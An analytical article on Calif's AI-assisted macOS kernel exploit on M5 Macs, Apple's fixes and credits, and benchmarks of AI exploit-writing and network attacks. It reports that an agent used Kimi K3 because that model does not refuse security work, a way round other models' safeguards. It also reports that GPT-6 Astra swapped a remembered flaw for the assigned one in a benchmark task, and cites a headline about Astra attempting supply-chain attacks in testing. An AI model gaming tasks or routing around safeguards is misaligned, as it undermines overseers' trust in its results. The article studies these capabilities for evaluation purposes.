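Coverage of the exploit rests largely on two texts, Calif's post and McMillan's article in the Journal, so the number of articles is not a count of independent confirmations. jericho.blog described the Journal's article as itself based on the post, which is only partly right because McMillan also had comments from Duong, Zalewski and Apple. None of the three, however, gave an independent account of what the model did.

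John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, blamed the Journal for the hyperbole, but Calif's own post was dramatic too. The newspaper reported experts' fears of a "Bugmageddon", a sudden flood of newly discovered flaws that technology staff would have to patch. Calif used the same word at the end of its post, where it predicted that the world was about to see how the best defences would fare in "the first AI bugmageddon".

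The most common distortion was to leave out the people. AppleInsider's *Anthropic's Mythos AI outsmarted Apple's Mac security systems* described the attack as Mythos's own, in which the model linked the bugs and then gained access to protected parts of the Mac. Engadget was closer to Calif's account and wrote that the researchers had worked with Mythos to identify the flaws and develop the exploit. Mythos belongs to Anthropic, and the only tools that Calif claims as its own work are the ones Maine built.

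Other errors were smaller. According to iDrop News' *The Ghost in the Machine*, the researchers drove to Apple's headquarters because they were excited by their discovery and impressed by what Mythos had done. Calif said they went to get its report read. Some readers also assumed that a kernel flaw that Apple fixed in macOS 26.5, with credit to Calif, was part of the exploit, but ironPeak pointed out that it was a different flaw.

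The OECD's database of AI incidents includes the case. The AI-generated summary in its entry, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Uncovers Critical macOS Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), attributes the label "incident or hazard" to the use of Mythos to develop a working exploit. The OECD warns that such entries don't represent its official views. "Hazard" fits the published facts better than "incident", since Calif took the exploit to Apple and has reported no use of it against anyone.

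### What one success leaves open

Calif had no comparison team working without the model, so its dates don't show how much time Mythos Preview saved. They are equally consistent with the same people needing two months on their own or only eight days. The model may also have helped much more with one part of the work than another. For example, it may have found in hours flaws that people would have missed, then added little to the exploit. Calif gives no breakdown of the six days that would show this, and doesn't report how many hours its staff worked or how much it cost to run the model.

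The team was also far from typical. Calif announced in the QEMU post that Blazakis had just left Apple, and Dang had spent years there. Calif doesn't say whether either of them had worked on the kernel's defences. Even without using anything confidential, they could have benefited from knowing how Apple's engineers build and test their software. A less experienced group with the same model might have found the same two flaws and then got stuck at MIE, where Calif says it needed its experts. The announcement is therefore poor evidence about what ordinary criminals could do with such a model, which is what worried many people in May.

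Calif's success would be much easier to interpret if the company listed every target it attempted, including the failures. Companies rarely announce failed attempts. A team with only a 10% chance of breaking any given target has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success if it tries ten. Someone who sees only the resulting announcement can't distinguish this team from one that succeeds every time. Calif wrote that its series would publish "whatever falls out" of pairing models with experts, and it describes the route into the Mac as an accidental discovery, so it did not name this target in advance and then report what happened.

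### The Black Hat talk and the missing report

Calif promised in May to publish its 55-page report once Apple had shipped a fix. When the fixes arrived in July, it said it would present the full exploit at Black Hat on 5 August and publish the report afterwards. Twinkle's post of that day links to the talk under the title "Apple macOS kernel exploitation with MIE: building on the ashes of 100 vulnerabilities". The number may refer to other flaws that the team found or studied before it arrived at these two. If so, the exploit drew on much more than six days' work, but the title alone is not enough to establish that.

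Twinkle promised a sequel that would compare its own reasoning with Calif's solution once the talk was public. In mid-November, more than three months later, the report was still missing from Calif (2026), the firm's index of its research on Apple. The index listed four articles published since the talk, all on other subjects, and its only entry about the MIE exploit was the July challenge. Calif may have released the report or the slides elsewhere, but the index contained no further account of how the experts and the model divided the work.

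Calif has since followed a similar pattern with the iPhone. Calif's *iPhone* (2026), posted on 16 October, includes four videos of attacks that the firm demonstrated that day at Hexacon, a security conference in Paris. The firm said it would release everything "in due time". The July post by Blazakis, Dang and Maine remains the most detailed explanation of the Mac exploit on Calif's site. It describes both flaws but does not mention Mythos Preview.

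## Apple's security notices and the fixes

Apple is the only organisation apart from Calif known to have received the 55-page report, so its records are the best available check on what Calif announced. Apple publishes a notice with each security update. Each entry lists the affected part of the system, the harm an attacker might do, the type of fix, the people who reported the flaw and the flaw's CVE number, its unique public identifier. The notices can show that a flaw existed and when Apple fixed it, but Apple doesn't use them to describe exploits, so they contain nothing about how Calif got past MIE.

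### Eleven weeks from report to fix

On Thursday 14 May, Calif wrote that it had handed over the report "early this week" at Apple Park, Apple's headquarters. Apple's only public response at the time was to tell the Journal that it was reviewing the findings. In a statement that MacRumors quoted, a spokesperson added that Apple takes "reports of potential vulnerabilities very seriously". Apple's policy, which it repeats at the top of each security notice, is not to confirm any security issue until it has investigated and a fix is available, so the word "potential" does not necessarily express doubt about the report.

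Apple released the fixes on 27 July in macOS 26.6. If Calif delivered the report on 11 May, Apple took 77 days, which is within the 90 days that many researchers give a company to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero did much to establish that convention.

Calif had set no public deadline. It promised to publish once Apple had fixed the flaws, and joked that it had paid for the attack's web domain for only one year. But its talk at Black Hat was on 5 August, 86 days after 11 May. Apple probably knew about the talk, since Calif thanked it in July for collaborating throughout the disclosure, and that would have given Apple a practical reason to finish the fixes before then.

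Apple fixed the two flaws in a scheduled release, along with many others, rather than in an emergency update. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything (July 2026)* (2026) described the flaws in that release as mostly "more of the usual". On 6 August, by contrast, Apple rushed out an update for a single flaw in Screen Sharing, which lets people control a Mac from another computer. If Screen Sharing was on, anyone who could reach the Mac over a network could log in to any account without the password. Apple had good reason to wait with Calif's two flaws, because the attack needed a program already running on the Mac and nobody outside the two companies was known to have it.

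It is less clear whether Apple fixed everything Calif reported. In May Calif said it would publish after Apple had fixed "the vulnerabilities and attack path". Apple's notices list the vulnerabilities but not the techniques Calif used to get from them to root access. Apple may have blocked the techniques without announcing it. If it didn't, someone who finds similar flaws might be able to reuse the techniques. In July Calif wrote that Apple continues to strengthen its defences, but did not say whether Apple had blocked this attack path.

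### A type confusion and an information leak

Both flaws are in software that lets a Mac use files stored on another computer. Offices and schools often share folders through a protocol called SMB, and WebDAV does a similar job over web connections. Part of the macOS client for each protocol runs inside the kernel, so a mistake there can affect the whole machine.

CVE-2026-64704, in the SMB client, is the type confusion. In this kind of bug, a program interprets one type of data as another, such as a date as a price, and may act on a value that makes no sense. In the kernel, an attacker may be able to use this mistake to corrupt memory.

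CVE-2026-64699, in the WebDAV client, is the information leak. The kernel sometimes passed memory to an ordinary program without first clearing or overwriting the old data in it, as it should. Such leaks help attackers because many defences depend partly on keeping the kernel's internal details secret.

Calif named the two flaws on the day the fixes came out. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) lists both numbers and, matching Calif's descriptions, calls one flaw a type confusion and the other a "memory initialization issue". This confirms that the flaws were real, that Calif described their classes correctly and that Calif reported them. Calif says the two flaws work together to give root on an M5 Mac, but Apple doesn't connect the two entries or mention MIE in either.

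### What macOS 26.5 fixed

Calif's exploit targeted macOS 26.4.1. Apple released macOS 26.5 on 11 May, three days before Calif announced the exploit. *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.5* (2026) credits Calif, Claude and Anthropic in one kernel entry. For much of May, readers could therefore easily have believed that Apple had fixed the exploit before the announcement.

Several writers drew the wrong conclusion from these facts. AI Beat (2026) wrote that the credit "closes out" the story of the M5 exploit. Private DevOps (2026) noticed that Apple's description of the flaw did not match Calif's description of its attack, but still told M5 owners to update to 26.5 or later, "where this is officially addressed".

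The flaw that Apple fixed in May was CVE-2026-28952, an integer overflow. This happens when a calculation's result is too large for the space set aside for it, so the program stores a wrong and often much smaller number. If the program uses that number to decide how much memory to reserve, it may reserve too little.

| | CVE-2026-28952 | CVE-2026-64704 | CVE-2026-64699 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of macOS** | Kernel | SMB client | WebDAV client |
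| **Class** | Integer overflow | Type confusion | Information leak |
| **Harm, according to Apple** | System crash | System crash | Disclosure of kernel memory |
| **Calif's share of the credit** | Calif with Claude and Anthropic Research | Calif with Claude and Anthropic Research | Bruce Dang of Calif |
| **Other finders credited** | None | Four entries, five names | None |
| **Fixed in** | macOS 26.5, 11 May | macOS 26.6, 27 July | macOS 26.6, 27 July |
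| **Part of the M5 exploit** | No | Yes | Yes |

The dates alone cast doubt on the early belief that macOS 26.5 fixed the flaws. Apple would have had to fix them and release the update within hours of receiving the report, and three days after the release Calif still described the fix as yet to come. The notice for 26.5 lists neither flaw, but this isn't conclusive because Apple sometimes adds entries to old notices. In May 2026, for example, 9to5Mac (2026) reported additions to the notice for an earlier system, macOS Sequoia 15.7.

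INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64704* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every release of macOS 26 before 26.6 as vulnerable, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64699* (2026) gives the same range for the WebDAV flaw. A Mac running 26.5 therefore still had both flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-28952* (2026) shows that the May flaw also affected iPhones and iPads, whereas the records for the exploit's two flaws list only macOS.

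Lutra Security's entry also shows that Apple reserved the number CVE-2026-28952 on 3 March, more than a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Large companies reserve CVE numbers in batches and assign them to flaws later, so the date doesn't indicate when anyone found or reported this flaw, and it isn't evidence that Calif found it without the model.

The confusion probably did little harm, since 26.5 fixed other flaws and was worth installing anyway. But for eleven weeks some M5 owners may have thought they had protection that did not yet exist. Calif has not said whether its finished exploit ran on 26.5. Both flaws were still in that version, but an unrelated change in the system can stop an exploit from working until someone adjusts it.

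### Why Apple's entries don't mention root

Apple's descriptions of the two flaws sound mild, given that the attack takes over the whole machine. Apple says an app may be able to use the SMB flaw "to cause unexpected system termination" (a crash) and the WebDAV flaw to "disclose kernel memory".

The main reason is that each entry describes one flaw and what it can do by itself. A leak reveals data but changes nothing. A type confusion can do serious damage, but an attacker who can't predict the kernel's contents will usually crash the Mac, particularly if it has memory tagging. Calif reached root only by using the flaws together, along with several other techniques. Apple has no entry for the combination because a CVE number identifies a single vulnerability.

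Apple does mention root when a single flaw is enough to gain it. In the same notice, it says an app might gain root privileges through any of six other flaws. Going by Apple's descriptions, these are mistakes in how macOS checks permissions, handles file paths or orders its operations, not memory corruption, so MIE wasn't designed to stop them. The pupil at the school Mac might have used one of them to gain root without corrupting the kernel's memory.

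But the rule of one entry per flaw doesn't fully explain the wording for the SMB flaw. For some other flaws in the July notice, Apple warns that an app may be able to crash the system "or corrupt kernel memory". Calif's chain depended on memory corruption, yet the SMB entry mentions only a crash. Apple doesn't explain how it chooses these phrases. It may have based the entry on another finder's report that showed only a crash, or it may have been cautious.

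The wording of Apple's notices matters because they give no severity scores, so administrators must use it to judge which updates are urgent or rely on outsiders. In *The July 2026 Apple Security Update Review* (2026), Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, took the phrase "remote attacker" instead of "remote user" as a hint that an attack needed no login. The review's honourable mentions included a different SMB flaw, which Apple had said could let a remote user corrupt kernel memory.

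The scores in public databases are not much more helpful. INCIBE rates the SMB flaw 9.8 out of 10 (critical) and the WebDAV flaw 5.5 (medium). A score of 9.8 normally means that an attacker can take over a system over a network, without an account or any action by the victim. That doesn't match Apple's description, which starts with an app on the Mac, or Calif's exploit, which starts with a local user. The score reached the database within a day of the fix, so it is probably based on a quick reading of Apple's one-line entry rather than a test of the flaw.

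OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-64704* (2026) shows the same critical score beside an AI-generated analysis, which concludes that the flaw "does not allow code execution or data disclosure". Apple never ruled out either one. The analysis treats the harm Apple mentioned as the worst possible and doesn't mention the exploit, with which Calif had already shown that the flaw could contribute to something far worse.

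### What the credits reveal about the model

Apple credits the WebDAV flaw only to "Bruce Dang of Calif.io". For the SMB flaw, its credit to Calif reads "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". Taken literally, these credits mean that Claude helped find the SMB flaw and Dang found the WebDAV flaw himself.

Calif had given a different impression in May, when it wrote that Mythos Preview helped identify "the bugs", in the plural. Given the credits, this may be compatible with its statement that Dang found them. For example, the model may have found the type confusion, and Dang may then have noticed the leak while looking through similar code. Calif may have left this out because the announcement was short.

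A neighbouring entry makes the literal reading more plausible. Apple fixed another WebDAV flaw on the same day, CVE-2026-64703, and credited it to "Bruce Dang of Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". Dang therefore received credit for two WebDAV flaws, one with Claude and one without. Researchers normally tell a company how to credit them, so Calif may have made the distinction on purpose.

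The absence of Claude's name is some evidence that Dang found the leak without the model, but not strong evidence. In the July notice, Apple credits Calif or its staff with ten flaws and mentions Claude for only two. Calif's staff probably used AI on at least some of the other eight, since the company sells AI-driven vulnerability research and had spent months publishing bugs it found with AI. Calif hasn't published a rule for crediting Claude, and its staff may mention the model only when it found the flaw or when Anthropic took part in the work.

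The credits that name Claude contain little information about what the model did. The wording is identical in the May and July notices, for three flaws of different classes, so it looks like a standard formula. It mentions Claude but not Mythos Preview. It also doesn't name anyone at Anthropic or explain what "Anthropic Research" contributed, which could have been anything from joint analysis to early access to a model. By comparison, Apple's credit for two flaws in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, names the people involved: "Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini with Claude, Anthropic".

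Apple also couldn't observe Calif's work. It could test whether a flaw was real, but it presumably relied on Calif's account of who found it and with what help. The credit to Claude therefore repeats that account and isn't independent evidence. Apple gives credit for reporting a flaw, so its notices don't cover who wrote the exploit or worked out how to get past MIE, the parts of the work for which Calif said it most needed its experts.

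### Five other names on the same flaw

Apple credits Calif and several others with finding the SMB flaw. The others are Claudio Bozzato and Francesco Benvenuto of Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, along with Aswin Kumar Gokulakannan, Peter Malone and someone who uses the name Kitten Food.

Apple doesn't say when it received each report, and the order of the names doesn't show it. The Cisco researchers come first in all three notices that cover the flaw, but the order of the last three entries varies. Calif is last in the notice for macOS 26.6 and in *About the security content of macOS Sonoma 14.8.8*, and second to last in *About the security content of macOS Sequoia 15.7.8*.

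Some of the others may have reported the flaw before Dang found it on 25 April. In that case Apple already knew about half of Calif's chain when the printed report arrived, and had more than 77 days to fix it. Others may have found it in June, but they are unlikely to have got the idea from Calif's announcement, which did not mention SMB or WebDAV.

Apple credits several people or small teams with finding this flaw, which weakens any claim that finding it took an exceptional model. They probably found it within a fairly short period, though the others may have used AI too, since Apple records a tool only if the finder mentions it. Apple also credits Malone with two more SMB flaws in July and a share of one in May, so at least one other researcher was searching the same code closely. The flaw is a familiar type of mistake in published source code, so several people could be expected to find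 it.

The others credited with finding the flaw may have seen only a way to crash a Mac, which would fit Apple's wording. No one else is known to have combined the flaw with a leak to reach root before Apple fixed it. Calif and the model may therefore still have done something exceptional in turning the flaw into an exploit.

Duplicate discovery also limits how much protection secrecy can give. Calif withheld all technical details for eleven weeks, which kept its own work from attackers but could not stop others from finding the flaw themselves. Apple's list includes only finders who reported the flaw, and a criminal or an intelligence service would have kept quiet. With at least five independent reports, it is quite possible that someone else knew of the flaw without reporting it. As more people search the same code with capable models, such overlaps should become more common, so a company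 that takes the full 90 days to fix a flaw accepts more risk than it used to.

The WebDAV leak made Calif's chain somewhat harder for a rival to reproduce. Apple credits only Dang with finding it, and a rival who had the SMB flaw would still have needed that leak or a substitute. In macOS 26.6 Apple fixed at least five other flaws that could let an attacker read kernel memory, but its short entries don't give enough detail to tell whether any of them could have replaced the WebDAV leak.

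### The fixes on older Macs

Apple also released the two fixes on 27 July for the previous two versions of macOS, in Sequoia 15.7.8 and Sonoma 14.8.8, so the flaws were not limited to the M5 or the newest macOS. INCIBE lists all earlier releases of versions 14 and 15 as vulnerable, but databases often fill in such ranges automatically, so the listing doesn't prove that the flaws date back to the first release of version 14. The records include no fix for macOS 13 or earlier and don't show whether those systems have the flaws.

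Macs that run macOS 14 and 15 are older models without MIE, the defence that made Calif's exploit notable. An attacker using the same two flaws on one of them would still face Apple's other defences. Calif nevertheless published a detailed explanation of both flaws on the day Apple released the fixes, before most owners could have installed them.

Calif could answer that the update had already revealed the flaws, since anyone can compare the software before and after a fix to see what Apple changed. *Password Fiction* (Esser, 2026) describes how Calif did this with the emergency Screen Sharing update in August and had a working exploit about four hours after starting. Four hours probably understates the work for most attackers and most flaws, because Calif's staff are unusually skilled and bypassing a password login is a very different problem from corrupting kernel memory in a controlled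 way. After Calif's post, less skilled attackers no longer had to find the two flaws, but they still had to build the exploit.

There is no public sign that anyone used the flaws in an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center reported that Apple had marked none of the July flaws as already exploited. OpenCVE lists the SMB flaw's estimated chance of exploitation in the near future as below 1% and shows that the flaw is not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. However, an attacker who used the flaws skilfully on a few chosen targets might have left too little evidence for anyone to notice.

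## Repeat attempts and controlled tests of AI exploit writing

In the July post that explained the SMB and WebDAV flaws, Calif challenged people, AI systems and mixed teams to build their own exploit from the two flaws and get from an ordinary account to root on a modern Mac with MIE fully on. Calif asked entrants to document how they reached root and post the result on X. They had nine days before the Black Hat talk, where Calif planned to reveal its own solution.

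A model that succeeded alone would have settled something that Calif's account leaves open, namely whether the experts were necessary.

### A challenge without controls

Calif described kernel exploitation on Apple's systems as one of the hardest and most interesting benchmarks for AI-assisted exploit development. A benchmark normally gives every participant the same task under the same conditions and counts the failures. Calif's challenge did neither, and it set no limit on time, cost or human help. It also included no way to check which work the experts did and which the model did, so a team could have credited the model with its experts' work, or the experts with the model's.

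Entrants also chose themselves, and nobody had to report a failed attempt, so the challenge had the same selection problem as Calif's own announcement.

The task was easier than Calif's own, because entrants received both flaws with a detailed explanation. They also knew that the two flaws were enough for a working exploit. Someone who has just found the flaws doesn't know this and may give up on a pair that would have worked. Calif called the challenge "deliberately artificial", since a person who only wanted root on a Mac might find an easier way.

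Because of these weaknesses, a failure is only weak evidence that a model can't do the work, though a well-documented success could have shown that it can.

### The attempt with Kimi K3

Matt Suiche, a security researcher, took up the challenge with his AI agent Twinkle after Bruce Dang called the agent out by name on X. An agent is a model connected to tools it can use by itself. Twinkle ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it on their own computers.

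By the morning of Calif's talk, Twinkle had worked for 43.0 active hours and used an estimated 8.82 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It could read and change some of the kernel's memory on its test machine, within tight limits, but it had not gained root access.

Suiche left the technical choices to the agent and acted more like a reviewer. He told it when an approach was a dead end, pushed it to think harder and sent it back to the crash logs. Such comments can save days of work, so the agent had some expert help, though far less than Calif's team gave Mythos Preview.

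Twinkle worked mainly on a virtual machine, whereas Calif's exploit ran directly on an M5. Twinkle attributed much of its trouble to this setting, because its remaining steps depended on chance events that were rare on a quiet virtual machine. It predicted that a busy physical Mac would produce them more often. It spent two days on this obstacle, partly because it kept analysing random behaviour. Twinkle also predicted that getting the rest of the way to root would take luck or better information, not new insight. It made that prediction without having reached root, so the attempt shouldn't count as a near success.

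It is also unclear whether the agent ever faced memory tagging. Twinkle wrote that every defence was on, but the four it listed don't include tagging, and it reported no crash from a mismatched tag. If tagging was off in the virtual machine, the attempt left out the main defence that Calif wanted people to overcome.

Twinkle used Kimi K3 because it doesn't refuse security work, and it may not have been the best model for the task. Twinkle wrote that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would have stopped the project at the first kernel crash report. Entrants without special access were therefore limited to models that would do this work, so Kimi K3's failure is weak evidence about Mythos Preview.

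The account comes from the agent itself, and its token counts are estimates. Suiche is recruiting for a team that will use agents to find and exploit flaws, so he has an interest in making agents look capable. The prominent admission that root was "not done" makes the account more credible.

There seems to have been little follow-up. As of early September, Suiche's blog listed no sequel, and Calif's index of its Apple research includes no results from the challenge. Other entrants may have posted on X, as Calif asked, but neither site mentions anyone else using the two flaws to gain root access.

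### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

Controlled tests make up for some of these weaknesses, because they give several models the same task and count the failures. Anthropic ran the first such tests on Mythos Preview before it announced the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's earlier models.

One test used flaws that the earlier model Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and came close 29 more times. The difference between the models is large, but the team didn't give an exact number of attempts, so the figures don't give a success rate.

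Anthropic called Opus 4.6's exploits crude because they worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that limits the damage from a compromised web page. Mythos Preview's 181 exploits came from a repeat of that experiment, so they probably have the same limitation.

A broader test required the models to find flaws as well as exploit them. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash on a scale from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over which code the program runs next). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 3 once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets, or about 1 in 700 entry points, but many of the other entry points may have contained nothing to exploit.

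In the April test most like Calif's task, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory corruption flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write a privilege escalation exploit for each, with no human help after the first prompt. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The two exploits that the team explained publicly need a permission that most hardened machines deny to ordinary users. The model's training data may have included descriptions of some of the flaws, but the team doubted that this explained the results, because they had seen the model write equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws.

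Mythos Preview found a number of Linux kernel flaws that allow a forbidden write to memory, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. It could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans, because of the kernel's layered defences. The Linux exploits it did complete were all local, like Calif's macOS exploit.

A flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, allows a rare comparison of AI exploit writing with and without human help. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaw with human guidance. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit in several hours without guidance. But the defences that would normally obstruct such an attack happened not to cover that code, so this is almost the reverse of the M5 case.

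According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. Carlini's team didn't report how often such attempts failed.

In June Anthropic published a test that is closer still to the Mac case. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) used 21 local privilege escalation flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had fixed in January and February, after the models' training data ended. Each model had three runs per flaw, starting from an ordinary account on a virtual machine. It received the program from before and after the fix, an automatic reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's short advisory. For each success, the testers rebuilt the exploit and ran it on a fresh machine.

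| Model | Flaws it could trigger, of 21 | Full escalations, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

The models differed modestly in triggering the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could use any of them to gain full control. Its eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 built most of the necessary parts in several runs but couldn't combine them.

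The 38% success rate, eight out of 21, counts a flaw as solved if any of its three runs worked. The rate over all 63 runs could be as low as 13%, if only one run worked for each of the eight flaws. The higher figure is more relevant to someone who can pay for repeated runs, but the lower one may be more realistic for a team with one chance at a particular pair of flaws.

### Two academic benchmarks

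Anthropic designed these tests and ran them on its own models, so measurements by outsiders are a useful check. Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as a success, but the Windows results show that causing a crash is often the easier part of writing an exploit.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divided exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty line of code to running any code the attacker wants. It tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, with V8's standard defences on. Each model received the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, then had 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool use. Automatic checks determined what the model had achieved, with no human or AI judge.

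The eight publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code and often crash it. Of these, only GPT-5.5 escaped V8's sandbox, and on only one flaw. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 flaws. *ExploitBench* found the same gap between triggering a flaw and gaining control through it as Anthropic's own tests did. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a November paper on exploit-writing agents, uses sandbox escape as its threshold and reports the share of runs that pass it.

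The results aren't fully independent of Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic ran the trials of its own models and gave the records to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. Mythos Preview's total rose to 21 flaws when extra prompts told it to keep going or to finish in time.

ExploitGym, a larger benchmark from four universities and research institutes, covers 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The models had two hours for each flaw and received an input that triggers it. In the standard version, the main defences were off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was one of two models that often wrote kernel exploits.

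Mythos Preview solved 44% of the tasks on ExploitBench with the defences on, but 17% on ExploitGym with most of them off. The benchmarks also had different targets, time limits and scoring, and these differences evidently mattered more than whether the defences were on. Since the success rate on one benchmark doesn't carry over to the other, neither rate can be applied to a Mac with MIE.

### Simulated company networks

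The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers and has no product to sell. Its main tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete a whole break-in. These tests measure persistence and planning across many machines rather than skill at building a single kernel exploit.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, used a cyber range called The Last Ones. Its 32 steps run from exploring a company's network to taking it over, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all the steps, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, more than ten times what Kimi K3 used on the Mac.

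The range had no security staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. On a second range, which simulated industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems. According to an AISI post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May and the industrial range in 3 of 10.

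Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The later version also completed a range that the earlier one had failed to complete, which is stronger evidence of progress.

By December AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers reviewed the network's security and did not plant a way in. A model therefore had to find a route they didn't know about. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

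GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is very probably above 70%. But the conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest the network was still a serious obstacle. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports no result for a Mythos model, so the test can't show whether OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic.

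### Whether only Mythos could do it

In the spring, Mythos Preview had few rivals at writing exploits, but people disagreed about how far ahead it was. Its lead depended on the skill being tested. GPT-5.5 was far behind on *ExploitBench*, the test that most directly measures building an exploit against active defences. Sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks, as the research organisation Epoch AI noted in its June review of the public evidence.

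That lead had ended by September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user to root. The exploit closely resembles Calif's, but the model built it with far less human help. The experts who supervised the test were allowed to check safety and confirm the findings, but not to suggest ideas or direct the research, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The model had a working exploit within 12 hours.

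OpenAI withheld the name of the operating system, so outsiders can't tell whether it used memory tagging or how its defences compare with Apple's. In a similar test on a browser, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the testers then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, reported that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this ability did not extend to fully hardened ones. This result was less dramatic than OpenAI's, but the two companies may have used different targets or allowed different amounts of time, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Irregular's result is a reason not to assume that Astra could have replaced Calif's experts on an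 M5.

Astra also scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that the model's knowledge of old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed with the assigned flaw, remembered a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and discovered two flaws that nobody had reported, so memory of old cases can't account for all of its ability.

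### Why the rates don't carry over to MIE

| Case | What the attacker started with | Defences | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calif's exploit | Ordinary account; the team found the flaws | MIE on an M5 Mac | Experts throughout |
| Kimi K3 | Ordinary account; both flaws | Virtual Mac; tagging not mentioned | A reviewer's comments |
| Windows kernel test | Ordinary account; the patch for each flaw | Windows kernel defences | None |
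| *ExploitBench* | Code running in V8; the patch for each flaw | V8's standard defences | None |
| Zero Energy | Access to the network, plus a head start | Hardened network, no defenders | None |
| OpenAI's system test | Ordinary account; no flaws | Hardened, product not named | Supervision without ideas |

The Windows test most resembles the Mac case, but its result of 8 out of 21 is not an estimate of the odds of success against MIE. Xiao and colleagues do not mention memory tagging among the defences. People have also published far more about attacking Windows and V8 than about getting past MIE, so a model could rely more on known methods in those tests.

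*ExploitBench* also differs in its scoring, because a model may submit as many attempts as it likes within its 300 turns and keeps credit for anything that works once. An exploit that depended on guessing a memory tag might eventually get full marks, although it would usually crash a real Mac. Mythos Preview did write a reliable exploit for one of the V8 flaws, though. It worked almost every time, whereas the public exploits had depended on chance.

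The tests were harder than Calif's task in some ways. The Windows test provided no source code, while Apple publishes the code that contained the two flaws Calif used. The models in the tests also had fixed budgets and couldn't ask anyone for help when they got stuck. The published success rates could therefore be too low for a team like Calif's, as well as too high.

Carlini and colleagues expect defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious to become much weaker, because models can get through tedious steps quickly, but they expect hard barriers to remain valuable. MIE does some of both. Its tags always catch certain errors, however many times an attacker tries. But a model can reduce the work of starting again with new flaws, and Apple relied partly on that work to deter attackers.

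### Known methods and new ones

In May, Duong thought Mythos was excellent at reproducing documented methods but had not yet shown it could invent new ones. The tests support much of this view of Mythos Preview in the spring. Its measured successes mostly involved known flaws or familiar classes of flaw, and layered defences stopped it in several cases.

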